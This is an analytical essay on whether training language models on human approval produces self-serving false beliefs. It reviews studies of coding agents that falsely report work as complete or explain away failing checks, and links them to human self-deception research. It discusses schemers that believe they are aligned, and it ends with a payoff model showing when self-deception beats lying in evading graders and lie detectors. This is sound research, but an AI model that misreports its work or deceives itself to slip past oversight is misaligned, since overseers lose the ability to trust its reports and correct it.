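# Self-serving belief distortions in AI systems trained on human approval

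## What counts as self-deception in a language model

People deceive themselves when they hold a false belief against the evidence, partly because the belief is welcome. The biologist Robert Trivers argued that self-deception evolved because people pass on a falsehood more convincingly when they believe it. Large language models have no such evolutionary history, but developers train them partly on whether people approve of their answers. A model that sincerely overrated its own skill, work or good conduct might win more approval than an accurate one. It would then have a self-serving distortion, meaning an error about oneself that leans in one's own favour. It is hard to find out whether any model has one, because a model can make false statements about itself for several reasons, most of which involve no self-deception.

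*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) describes a case from a real programming session. A developer asked a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands on its own, to repair a program that could not find its database tables. The agent added some calls and reported that the change "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program look for them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined its routine only after the developer complained, and found that it discarded every piece of database code because each piece began with a comment.

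Yang and colleagues checked 435 agent reports against the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37%. In a session from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a developer asked for an item-by-item check, and the agent answered that 10 of 10 tasks were complete. The developer's next message reported a missing database column. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), Zeng, Liu and Lin gave nine leading recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, long chains of programming steps. In 52% of the failed steps, the agent reported the step complete and mentioned no shortcoming.

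### Four explanations of a false report

Suppose the agent that says "fixed" now has to make a decision that depends on whether the code works, such as whether to run one more check or whether to build the next component on top of it. Its decision helps distinguish between four explanations of its report.

The agent may be lying. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception by a language model as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. If the agent is deceiving in this sense, the information that the code fails is in its written reasoning or internal activity when it writes the report. We would also expect the agent to act on that information and avoid relying on the code. Halstead and Westover gave OpenAI's o3-mini tasks beyond its abilities, such as carrying out a long algorithm by hand, and found that its written reasoning frequently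 showed an intention to deceive. They add that when a model produces no written reasoning, it can be unclear whether the cause is deception, a wish to please, or hallucination.

An agent that writes "Fixed" may be indifferent to the truth. Successful tasks usually end with that word, and the agent could write it for that reason alone, without any internal process that determines whether it is true. If the agent were purely indifferent, it would make the claim equally often after good and bad work, and the claim would have no bearing on its later decisions. The agents that Zeng and colleagues tested reported completion without reservation in 73% of the steps that passed and 52% of those that failed. This gap suggests they were not purely indifferent, but it is small enough that indifference can still explain much of their behavior.

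Alternatively, the agent may not know that its code is wrong. An ignorant agent reports on the code and relies on it in good faith. It should sometimes underrate its code as well as overrate it, make smaller mistakes when someone supplies the missing information, and judge a stranger's code just as badly. Zeng and colleagues found clear instances. One agent, Claude Fable 5.1, built a web-page layout engine that passed every public test but sized certain elements wrongly. Only 2 public tests covered those elements, compared with 22 hidden tests. Tests that an agent writes for itself are no better a safeguard, because they repeat its misreading of the specification.

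Missing information cannot be the whole explanation, though. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files and counted a file as read if the agent had seen a single line unique to it. Agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs, and in 52.8% of those incomplete runs they explicitly claimed a complete review, even though their transcripts recorded which files they had opened. But an agent can overlook what is in a long transcript, and the paper deliberately defines overclaiming without reference to intent, so its figures rule out little beyond a lack of data.

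The remaining possibility is a false belief that helps the agent earn reward. The agent treats the code as working, relies on it, and would be surprised by the failure, to the extent that it can be surprised. Unlike in honest ignorance, the agent arrived at this belief rather than its opposite because beliefs of this kind lead to reports that earned reward. The error should therefore be in the agent's favor, and it should be larger for the agent's own work than for another's.

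Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay based mostly on work with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6, reports that a model that has just presented unfinished work as finished will typically admit the gap at once when a user asks whether it completed the full instructions. The model may have known about the gap all along, or the question may have prompted a check it had not made. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) criticises an experiment of this type because a later answer does not establish what the model believed when it gave the earlier one. The Redwood essay is similarly cautious about the excuses models invent for stopping early, saying it is hard to tell whether the models believe them.

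### What the word requires

Philosophers disagree about whether a false belief that benefits the believer counts as self-deception. The traditional view models self-deception on deception between two people, in which one person knows that a claim is false and intentionally gets another to believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes two paradoxes that arise when one person plays both roles. In the static paradox, the self-deceiver must at once believe the claim, as victim, and disbelieve it, as deceiver. In the dynamic paradox, the self-deceiver must carry out a deceitful plan while being taken in by it, although the plan should fail if its target knows it is deceitful.

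Intentionalists hold that self-deception is intentional, and they avoid the contradiction in deceiving oneself by dividing the person. Some divide the person over time. In one example, an official destroys the records of a crime, plants false diary entries, and forgets having done so. A year later she reads the diary and sincerely believes she is innocent. Others divide the mind, from Amélie Rorty's nearly independent sub-agents to Donald Davidson's more modest boundary between conflicting attitudes. Division over time doesn't fit much everyday self-deception, which often happens in an instant, with no time to forget anything. Dividing the mind can introduce a hidden deceiver that needs as much explaining as the original behaviour.

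Revisionists drop the intention, the double belief, or both. The best-known account is that of the philosopher Alfred Mele. Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, gives four conditions that together are enough for a person to enter self-deception in acquiring a belief:

1. The belief is false.
2. The person treats relevant data in a motivationally biased way.
3. This biased treatment causes the belief, and does so in a normal rather than a freakish manner.
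4. The data that the person has at the time support the opposite belief better.

In Mele's account, people deceive themselves without planning to. A scholar whose paper has been rejected by a journal interprets the referees' sound objections as misunderstandings. A student interprets a classmate's refusals as playing hard to get. Other people turn their attention away from unwelcome evidence, or search hard for support and miss the obvious objection. Mele relies on an experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, in which doubt appeared where the conclusion was threatening. Kunda had 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine endangered women by causing a breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the link less convincing than women who consumed little, and less convincing than the men did. Among the men, consumption made only a small difference, in the other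 direction. When the article described a milder hazard, the difference among the women disappeared.

Critics object that wanting something to be true biases people only some of the time, and that an intention to deceive oneself would explain when it does. Mele answers that how much people fear a particular mistake also varies from case to case. A scholar who dreads submitting a flawed paper will check it carefully, but may still deceive himself about its rejection, when being wrong would do him less harm.

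The intentionalist definition is hard to apply to a language model because one would have to show that the model has intentions, which is an unsolved problem, and that one of them is to mislead itself. Mele's conditions are easier to test. Researchers can check whether a claim is false and whether the evidence in the model's transcript pointed the other way, and they can test causes by changing the evidence or the training. The word "motivationally" is harder to apply, since a model may want nothing at all. Training history is a workable substitute for motivation, so that a treatment of evidence counts as biased in the relevant sense if it favours conclusions that training rewarded. This is a weaker condition than desire, and a critic could reply that it leaves only what Mele calls cold bias, such as giving too much weight to vivid examples. But there is no particular reason for cold bias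 to favour the one who has it, so an error that favours the model, and that grew under reward, would be hard to dismiss as cold bias.

The substitution also suggests an answer to the objection about selectivity. Training penalizes false claims that are easy to catch but may reward those that are hard to catch. The Redwood essay reports a similar pattern, with overselling occurring mostly on large, difficult tasks and on tasks that a program cannot easily check. Later versions of Mele's account will be harder to apply to language models, because they also require that the person consciously sees a significant chance of being wrong and mistakes biased reasoning for careful reasoning.

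Some behaviour of coding agents already resembles Mele's second condition. In a trial that Zeng and colleagues describe, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash saw its program return an invalid value where the documentation specified zero. It accepted the result because the older code did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left. In another trial, Claude Fable 5.1's own checking tool flagged 11 faulty methods, and the agent judged them acceptable. Both agents explained away evidence against their work and reached the conclusion that let them finish. A transcript alone cannot show whether reward taught them to do this or whether they believed their conclusions.

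### How developers train a model on approval

Developers first train a network on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. The resulting base model continues text but does not yet behave as an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which completes a sentence about the US president in 2006 with George W. Bush's name and then continues with unrelated web text. Developers then train the base model on sample exchanges so that it answers questions instead of extending them.

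Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes next. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) made its form of RLHF standard. The team at OpenAI hired 40 contractors to rank several answers to the same prompt from best to worst. The rankings covered about 33,000 prompts.

People are too slow to judge every answer that a model produces in training, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the choices. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry formula turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer:

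$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

The probability that a person will choose one response over another is modeled using only the difference between the two responses' scores. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance, a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Developers adjust the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

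In the last step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left to itself this process would find freak answers that happen to score well, so developers add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. With $\pi$ for the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the starting model, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

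The first term is the average reward. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the exact solution, in which the best model multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one.

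A hypothetical example shows how strong this is. A starting model writes "I changed the code but have not confirmed that it works" four times for every time it writes "Fixed", and the reward model scores "Fixed" one point higher. With $\beta = 0.5$, training multiplies the odds of "Fixed" by $e^2$, about 7.4, so the trained model writes it 65% of the time. With $\beta = 0.25$, it does so 93% of the time. Whether the sentence is true affects the reward only to the extent that the raters noticed. A liar, an indifferent writer and a sincere believer who produce the same sentence get the same reward, because the reward does not depend on what the writer believes.

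RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert describes how a growing share of training uses verifiable rewards, where a program checks a mathematical answer or runs the code. Developers also replace human raters with language models acting as judges, which can be misled in the same ways. Yang and colleagues cite a model that learned to insert assurances of success into its output, which raised its judge's scores without making the model more accurate. "Approval training" means RLHF and any other training that rewards a model for how much a person, or a stand-in for a person, likes its answer.

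### Measuring an error about oneself

Researchers often ask a model for its probability of succeeding at a task, then compare its answers with the results. A made-up record of ten tasks is enough to show the main measures.

| Stated probability | Tasks | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 70% | 5 | 2 | 3 |

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. The model is poorly calibrated here because it succeeded on 80% of the tasks it gave a 90% chance of success and on 40% of those it gave a 70% chance. Overconfidence is the mean prediction minus the mean success rate, when the difference is positive. Here the mean prediction is 80% and the mean success rate is 60%, so the overconfidence is 20 percentage points.

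Discrimination is how well the model's ratings separate its successes from its failures. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Six successes and four failures make 24 pairs. The success has the higher rating in 12 of them and ties in 10, so the AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

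A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. If it answered "60%" to all ten tasks, it would be perfectly calibrated but have an AUROC of 0.5. Subtracting 20 points from every estimate in the table would remove the overconfidence without changing the AUROC. Poor discrimination is a sign of ignorance, while overconfidence is a bias that flatters the model. The completion claims in the study by Zeng and colleagues show both problems. If "complete" counts as a high rating and everything else as a low one, the rates of 73% and 52% give an AUROC of about 0.6 for the nine models combined.

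A stated probability is still a self-report, something a model says when asked about itself. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) distinguishes how likely a model says its answer is to be true from how committed it says it is to defending that answer, two things that a single number can blur. The paper adds that neither number directly establishes an internal belief.

### Four tests

A claim that approval training has given a model self-serving false beliefs has to pass four tests. The error must flatter the model (direction). It must shrink when the same question is about another model (self-specificity). The men in Kunda's experiment provided a similar comparison, since the article did not threaten them. The error must also affect what the model does as well as what it says, for instance by leading it to skip a check (belief). Finally, approval training must produce the error or enlarge it (cause).

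| Explanation | Direction | Self-specificity | Belief | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | passes | can pass | fails | can pass |
| Indifference to truth | can pass | can pass | fails | can pass |
| Ignorance | usually fails | fails | passes | fails |
| False belief that pays | passes | passes | passes | passes |

Whether a model's errors favour it is the easiest test of self-deception to pass, and it proves the least. *AgentSWE* (2026), a study of models that build other agents, found that records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. The sample is small, and honest ignorance can produce the same asymmetry. An agent that works until it sees no more faults will stop with only unseen faults left, so any remaining errors in its report will make its work look better than it is.

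If a model's error is not specific to itself, the model may simply be a lenient judge. A model that overrates all code will overrate its own, so its high opinion of its own code needs no separate explanation. Testing for self-specificity does not rule out lying or indifference, because a model could easily learn to promote only its own work. Only the test of belief rules them out, and it is the hardest to run because it needs evidence from the model's actions or internal activity rather than from its answers to more questions.

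An error could meet all of these criteria and still be unrelated to approval. Mele cites a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague, and a base model learns from text written by people who overrate themselves in this way. Comparing a model before and after approval training, or training copies of it on different rewards, can separate errors it inherited from errors that approval added. Coding agents also need to be compared with agents trained on verifiable rewards, where a program decides what counts as success. An agent trained this way might learn to treat a passed test as proof of success even if no person ever approved its report.

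## The evolutionary theory of self-deception in humans

Psychologists have often explained inflated self-ratings, like those of the professors in Mele's survey, by the pleasure people take in thinking well of themselves. In 1976, Trivers suggested another explanation in one sentence of his foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. Animals deceive one another, so natural selection should favour animals that spot deception. It should then favour deceivers that are unaware of some of their own motives, because they will not betray themselves by "the subtle signs of self-knowledge".

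Thirty-five years later, von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, developed the sentence into a full theory. They claim that a deceiver who believes the falsehood has three advantages. Suppose a woman selling a used car has convinced herself that a grinding noise in the gearbox is harmless. When a buyer asks about it, she shows none of a liar's nervousness. She also has less mental work to do than a liar, who has to remember both the truth and the story and keep them apart. If the gearbox later fails, the buyer may treat her more leniently, because people usually punish an honest mistake less than a fraud.

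The theory also covers people's general opinion of themselves. Someone who sincerely overrates her ability shows more confidence than it justifies, and von Hippel and Trivers argue that this brings many social advantages.

The theory assumes that people detect lies well enough to make lying risky. In *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019), the economists Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele note that participants in laboratory studies do only slightly better than chance, but that these studies may understate how well people do outside the laboratory, where the people we try to deceive include spouses, recruiters and loan officers. It is also uncertain whether self-deception removes the signs of lying. In *The Body Knows What the Mind Does Not*, people who had received only uncertain feedback about their own performance still had skin responses typical of deception. The paper suggests that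 this could reflect either a "partial lie" or self-deception, and if it was self-deception, it did not hide the physical signs.

### How people avoid the truth

Von Hippel and Trivers, like some philosophers who address the paradoxes of self-deception, divide the mind into parts. A person can have an unconscious memory or attitude that conflicts with a conscious one, and automatic processes can run separately from controlled ones. But much self-deception doesn't require such a conflict, because biases affect what people learn and how they interpret it.

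Bias can affect how long people search for information, how they interpret it and how they remember it. Von Hippel and Trivers cite work by Peter Ditto and David Lopez, who gave people a saliva test with a paper strip that never changed colour. Those who believed an unchanged strip meant a health risk waited longer before accepting the result than those who believed it meant good health. When Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, each side found the study that agreed with it more convincing. Michael Conway and Michael Ross found that students who had taken an ineffective study-skills course remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had said at the time, which made the course look useful.

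People also rationalise, finding a flattering explanation for something they have already done. In *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception*, some participants took a test with the answers available, then predicted their scores on later tests without the answers. Those who scored high on a questionnaire measure of self-deception predicted 6.58 correct answers on the second test and got 4.84, apparently because they had credited their first score to their own ability. On the third test they predicted 5.95 and got 4.95, and by the fourth the gap was no longer statistically significant. A separate measure of the wish to impress others did not predict these errors, so the participants were probably not just trying to impress the experimenters.

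How long such a belief lasts depends on how clearly the evidence contradicts it. *The influence of different negative feedback on the decay of self-deception* used a similar series of tests. The inflated predictions disappeared by the third test when the negative feedback was clear, but were still present on the fourth when feedback was ambiguous or absent.

### What critics dispute

Pinker (2011), in *Representations and decision rules in the theory of self-deception*, finds Trivers's argument convincing when there is an audience to deceive, but objects that psychologists apply it to any flattering error. In his view, a self-deceiver needs two representations of the same fact, one accurate and one distorted, and the part of the mind with the accurate one must control what information reaches the other part. The distorted version helps the person deceive others, while the accurate one keeps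 the person in touch with reality. A thermostat that reads too high has only one representation, so it is wrong but not self-deceived. Pinker asks whether people who overrate their own looks have a more accurate picture stored anywhere in the brain.

Von Hippel and Trivers hold that people can deceive themselves without having the truth stored anywhere in their minds. If withholding a fact from a buyer can deceive him, avoiding the fact can deceive the seller in the same way. On their account, the car seller who takes care never to have the gearbox inspected deceives herself, even though she never learns what is wrong with it. Pinker would call this a bias rather than self-deception. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but it affects what counts as evidence, because an experimenter who accepts Pinker's definition must find the accurate representation as well as the false statement.

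Pinker also argues against the view that self-deception is useful even without an audience, for instance because optimism gets people to act. Suppose a venture has a 35% chance of success and is worth attempting, but a person acts only when she thinks her chances are above 50%. Believing that the chance is 70% would get her to act. Lowering her threshold to 30% would too, and she would still have an accurate belief for every other decision that depends on it. Pinker compares the inflated belief to a thermometer that someone has set to read too warm so that he stops overdressing. He would also misjudge the temperature on a freezing night and leave his plants outside.

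Economists who defend the private benefits of overconfidence could answer that people cannot always change their threshold for acting. In models that *Strategically delusional* (Soldà, Ke and colleagues, 2019) traces to Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, people value the present too highly and put too little effort into projects whose benefits come later. Overestimating their own ability offsets this. Pinker would ask why evolution did not correct the impatience instead. His objection is much weaker when there is an audience, because other people respond to signs of what a person believes and cannot see her threshold.

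One long-term study gives some support to the social version. According to Soldà and colleagues, it followed 894 Australian schoolboys over two school years. Scientific American's *Living a Lie* reports that boys who overrated their athletic ability became more popular, but that overconfidence predicted neither better mental health nor better performance. Boys who overrated their intelligence gained no popularity. The researchers suggested that intelligence may have mattered less to teenage boys than sport did, which is plausible, but the theory did not predict it.

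In *Protesting too much*, McKay, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec ask why, if smooth deception is so valuable, everyone is not a psychopath, able to lie without guilt. They suggest that people deceive themselves to avoid seeing themselves as dishonest, a process they call self-signalling, and that any success in deceiving others is a by-product. In their account, one part of the mind produces statements such as "I am a confident person", and another part, which has no direct access to the first, interprets them much as a stranger would and may discount them as self-serving. The person may keep making them anyway, because a pessimistic statement has no obvious ulterior motive and so would be believed.

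Someone can repeat a flattering statement sincerely, out of something like compulsion, without ever being convinced by it, which makes it harder to infer people's beliefs from what they say. Schwardmann and van der Weele tested the idea that people inflate their beliefs to reduce guilt about lying, and found no evidence for it. Their test covered only part of self-signalling, which can also concern a person's looks, prospects or family.

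### Overconfidence without a motive

Some apparent overconfidence comes from chance. If 50 of 100 drivers are careful and never crash, and the other 50 are careless and each have a 40% chance of crashing, about 20 drivers will crash. That leaves 80 with clean records, 50 of them careful, so each of the 80 can reasonably estimate a 62.5% chance of being careful. In a survey, 80% of drivers would correctly reason that they are probably in the safer half. The average of all 100 probabilities is still 50%, so experimenters learn more by asking people for probabilities than by asking whether they are above average.

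Noise also produces errors that depend on how hard a test is. A sensible person combines what she expected, $m$, with an imperfect impression of how the test went, $s$:

$$\text{estimate} = m + k(s-m)$$

The weight $k$ lies between 0 and 1, and is smaller when the impression is less reliable. Suppose everyone expects 15 correct answers out of 30, and the weight is 0.8 for a person's own score but 0.5 for other people's scores, which she knows less about. If impressions are right on average, the estimates are as follows.

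| Test | Actual average score | Estimate of own score | Estimate of others' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 24 | 22.2 | 19.5 |
| Hard | 6 | 7.8 | 10.5 |

After an easy test, people tend to underestimate their own scores but still think they did better than others. After a hard test, they tend to overestimate their scores but think they did worse than others. Soldà and colleagues found the first pattern in participants who answered about 24 of some 30 questions correctly. The participants slightly underestimated their scores but placed themselves about 20 percentage points too high in the ranking. Soldà and colleagues note that Don Moore and Paul Healy had also linked such combinations to the difficulty of the task.

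Regression to the mean can also make low scorers look overconfident. For example, two students of equal ability might both predict a score of 20, but by luck one scores 16 and the other 24. A researcher who looks only at low scorers would see the unlucky student and conclude that weak students overrate themselves. The lucky student would be among the high scorers and seem too modest. The two errors cancel, so regression to the mean cannot make a whole group overconfident on average.

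Because of these effects, a survey in which most people rate themselves highly is weak evidence for or against Trivers's theory. To test the theory, an experimenter has to give one randomly chosen group a reason to persuade others and compare it with a group that took the same test but had no such reason.

### Does expecting to persuade raise confidence?

Schwardmann and van der Weele ran an experiment with 288 participants in Munich, who had ten minutes to solve 15 pattern puzzles from an intelligence test. The economists then told half of them, the contestants, that they could earn €15 by convincing other participants, the "employers", that they had done well. The other half heard nothing about this. Everyone then privately estimated the probability that they had scored in the top two of a random group of four. They had the best chance of winning a €3 lottery prize if they stated what they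 really believed.

Contestants gave an average probability of 62.0%, compared with 57.8% in the control group. The difference of 4.2 percentage points was barely significant (p = 0.049) and stopped being significant when the economists removed one control participant who had answered 5%. They therefore repeated the experiment with 400 people and found a larger difference, 60.8% compared with 54.4% (p = 0.006).

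Exactly half of the participants can be in the top two, so accurate probabilities would average 50%. In the first experiment, the control group averaged almost 8 points above that, although its members had no prospect of persuading anyone. The announcement added about 4 more points. The control group's overconfidence may come from a habit of self-promotion that people carry into every test they take, or the puzzles may have felt easier than they expected. The experiment isolates only the overconfidence that responds to an immediate opportunity to persuade, which was the smaller part in the first experiment.

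Soldà and colleagues tested the same prediction with 600 online participants. After a general-knowledge test, half first wrote an essay to convince reviewers they had done well, then estimated their scores for a reward. The other half did the two tasks in the opposite order. Those who wrote the essay first gave estimates 0.65 of a question higher (p = 0.045) and believed they had beaten 72.9% of the others, compared with 69.8% for those who estimated first. Actual scores were almost the same in the two groups.

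A smaller laboratory replication with 100 students produced less clear results. Those who wrote first gave estimates 1.72 questions higher, but the difference was not significant. Their overconfidence was 2.82 questions higher, a highly significant difference. But they had also scored 1.1 questions lower on the test, which accounts for more than a third of that gap.

Some online participants could choose ten questions on which to see their results. Those preparing to persuade had answered 80% of their chosen questions correctly, compared with 67% for those preparing to be accurate. This difference came mainly from the accuracy group choosing unusually hard questions, rather than from the persuaders seeking flattering results. In the laboratory, however, the persuaders did choose questions on which they had done better than on the test as a whole. Soldà and colleagues found no clear evidence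 for their prediction that freedom to choose feedback would increase the effect on confidence.

Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017) studied the search for information more directly in *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*. They offered people money to write a persuasive message about a man called Mark, either favourable or unfavourable, after watching videos in which he behaved well or badly. According to Better Blokes, a men's support organisation, if the first videos showed Mark behaving badly, participants who had to present him favourably kept watching until they saw him do something good. Participants came to believe the view they had to promote, and those who searched in the most biased way wrote the most persuasive messages.

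Biased searching could help a writer even without self-deception, though, because a person who has seen more of Mark's good deeds has more to write about. People who try harder to earn the money might also search more selectively and write better. Smith and colleagues randomly assigned the message to promote, but participants chose how to search, so the link between biased search and persuasive writing is weaker evidence than the effect of the assignment on beliefs.

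Schwardmann and van der Weele's *Persuasion and self persuasion* (2020) sets Trivers's theory beside a rival explanation for the change in beliefs. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think human reasoning is shaped by the need to find arguments that persuade others. If so, people may convince themselves as a by-product of looking for arguments on one side. Soldà's participants estimated their scores after writing an essay praising their own performance, so either theory could explain the result. The Munich result is harder to explain as a by-product, because participants gave their estimates before meeting anyone, and at the interview they would only state a probability.

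Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and van der Weele studied more experienced persuaders in *Self-Persuasion* (2022), using international debating competitions where organisers assign the sides at random. Debaters shifted their factual beliefs towards the side they had to argue and became more confident in its case. The effects were smaller than in laboratory studies, but they persisted after an hour of arguments from both sides and when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger. The debaters were therefore unlikely to be only pretending to believe their side. The study does not settle the dispute with Mercier and Sperber, because debaters spend their preparation time looking for arguments.

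### Does overconfidence persuade?

Self-deception is useful only if the inflated belief also influences other people. Before the interviews in Munich, each contestant saw a ball drawn from a virtual urn of 20. The urn held 15 black balls if the contestant was in the top two and 15 red balls otherwise. A black ball therefore suggested a place in the top two but was sometimes misleading, so chance made some contestants more confident than others who had done equally well. Each contestant then met four employers and told them only the probability that he or she was in the top two. The employers earned more for judging correctly.

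Across 384 ratings, employers rated contestants who had drawn a black ball 5.7 percentage points higher than equally successful contestants who had drawn a red one. Schwardmann and van der Weele estimate that each extra point of private confidence raised an employer's rating by 0.32 points, with a wide margin of error (0.07 to 0.57). Private confidence affected ratings even among contestants who stated the same probability. This suggests that employers picked up something about the contestants' beliefs from their faces or manner, which is close to Trivers's original claim.

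Together, the two halves of the experiment imply a small benefit. If each point of confidence raises an employer's rating by 0.32 points, an extra 4.2 points of confidence would raise it by about 1.3 points. The black ball gave honest information that happened to mislead some people, so the interviews tested whether confidence persuades, whatever its source.

In other sessions, employers first read a short guide to the signs of lying. The economists expected confidence to matter more in these sessions, as Trivers's theory implies, but the estimated effect was negative and not significant. By chance, very few contestants in these sessions had received misleading balls, which makes the result almost impossible to interpret. In the online study by Soldà and colleagues, reviewers guessed scores about half a question higher for people who had written their essays first. The difference was no longer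 statistically significant once the researchers compared the guesses with the actual scores.

Lamba and Nityananda (2014), in *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others*, looked for the effect among students in real classes. On the first day of a course, 72 students rated their own ability and that of their classmates. Compared with their final marks, 45% were underconfident, 40% were overconfident and 15% were accurate, according to Pursuit's *People Who Lie to Themselves are Better at Lying to Others*. Classmates overrated the overconfident students and underrated the underconfident ones, and did so again six weeks later, when they knew each other better.

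This pattern is hard to interpret because overconfidence and overrating are both measured against the final mark. Suppose a student who usually earns 65 has a bad day and gets 58. If she and her classmates all predicted 65, she seems overconfident by 7 marks and they seem to have overrated her by 7, although nobody has deceived anyone. Such noise can by itself create a correlation between the two measures. The study also didn't randomly vary confidence, so a student's relaxed manner or earlier successes could have influenced both her own opinion and her classmates'.

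*Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive* (Wright, Berry and colleagues, 2015) reports that people with a self-deceptive personality were less credible than others when instructed to lie to a group. This counts against a looser version of Trivers's theory, in which self-deceivers are simply better deceivers. Trivers's own theory is compatible with the result because it is about people who believe what they say, and it gives no reason to expect them to be good at lies they know they are telling.

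A confident manner is most persuasive when listeners cannot check the claim. *This Examined Life* describes experiments in which observers thought overconfident people more capable than people who judged themselves accurately. The overconfident people had a calm manner and a factual tone, and they avoided bold claims that others could easily refute. The Munich employers were in much the same position as these observers, since they heard one sentence from each contestant and had no other evidence.

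### From persuasion to natural selection

These experiments give good evidence that the prospect of persuading others can raise people's private confidence by a few percentage points, and reasonable evidence that confidence makes people more persuasive. Trivers's theory also requires that the tendency to deceive oneself was heritable, and that ancestors who had it left more descendants despite the harm from misjudging their own strength. None of the experiments tested this. They measured outcomes like popularity at school or winning a €15 prize, which are at best distant proxies for reproductive success.

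Mathematical models can show that self-deception could evolve. Soldà and colleagues cite models by Aviad Heifetz and others in which natural selection need not produce accurate beliefs when an individual's beliefs affect how others behave. Such models do not show that human ancestors met these conditions, or that the benefits of self-deception were large enough to matter.

Von Hippel told Scientific American that people "seem to intuitively understand" that they will convince others better if they first convince themselves. The experiments do not show where this understanding comes from. The participants adjusted their beliefs within minutes of hearing about a reward, which could reflect an evolved mechanism or a habit learned over years of winning praise, jobs and arguments with confident claims.

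## Whether training on approval rewards false beliefs about oneself

If people can learn to deceive themselves because confident claims bring them praise and jobs, a language model trained on approval might learn to do the same. Two works from 2023 argued that AI systems could come to deceive themselves. Both dealt mainly with a system's beliefs about its own alignment, that is, whether it has the aims people want it to have.

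Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that developers could fail to detect that an AI system's plan was dangerous even if they could read its internal beliefs and make it assert only what it believes, because the system could be wrong about itself. If it sincerely considered the plan safe, questioning it would not reveal the danger, and the people in charge would be unlikely to stop the plan. Hendrycks expects competition between AI systems to favour this kind of error because, as Trivers argued, self-deception brings the benefits of deception with less risk of detection.

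*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) asks whether AI systems will perform well in training as a way of gaining power later. Carlsmith calls such systems schemers and usually pictures them as knowing what they are doing. But a political candidate who really wants status can believe that he is running to help people, and his sincerity makes him more convincing to voters who are looking for signs of lying. AI systems will probably face closer scrutiny for lies than people do, especially if developers learn to detect lies from a model's internal activity. Selection could then favour models that believe they are aligned, whether or not they are. Carlsmith thinks something like this "might well occur", and therefore advises developers to use lie detectors to test models but not to train them.

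A schemer that deceives itself about its motives is not necessarily safer than one that lies about them. Carlsmith sees little difference between the two if some process inside the model would still lead it to seize power when the time was right, except that some lie detectors might fail to detect the self-deceived model. If the model were so deceived that it would no longer take such an opportunity, Carlsmith would not call it a schemer.

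Carlsmith also considers the more general possibility that training could give a model any false belief that improves its performance. For example, a model might come to believe that playing along in training will protect its goals from change, even if it won't. Carlsmith notes that this departs from a common assumption in work on AI risk that advanced systems will have accurate beliefs and act rationally on them.

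### When a false belief pays

Both arguments require lies to be easier to catch than sincere errors, but neither work calculates how much easier. The following payoff model is an illustration that appears in neither work.

An agent has failed at a task and has to report on it. If it admits the failure, it earns nothing. If it claims success and the grader accepts the claim, it earns a reward $R$, and if the grader catches the false claim, it loses $C$. The grader catches an agent that knows it is lying with probability $p$, and one that sincerely believes it succeeded with probability $q$. The sincere agent also pays a cost $d$, because it relies on its false belief and makes mistakes later. The expected payoffs are

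$$\text{lying} = (1-p)R - pC$$

$$\text{self-deception} = (1-q)R - qC - d$$

Subtracting one from the other shows that self-deception pays better than lying when

$$(p-q)(R+C) > d$$

The left side is the reduction in the chance that a grader catches the agent, multiplied by the sum of the reward the agent loses and the penalty it receives if caught. The right side is what the agent loses by believing something false.

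With $R=1$, $C=4$, $p=0.3$, $q=0.1$ and $d=0.2$, lying has an expected payoff of −0.5, so an agent that knew it had failed would do better to admit it. Self-deception has an expected payoff of 0.3, which is better than either lying or admitting failure. If lies were as hard to catch as errors, so that $p$ fell to 0.1, lying would earn 0.5. Self-deception is better than lying only when $p$ is above 0.14, so with these numbers a small difference in detection is enough to favour it.

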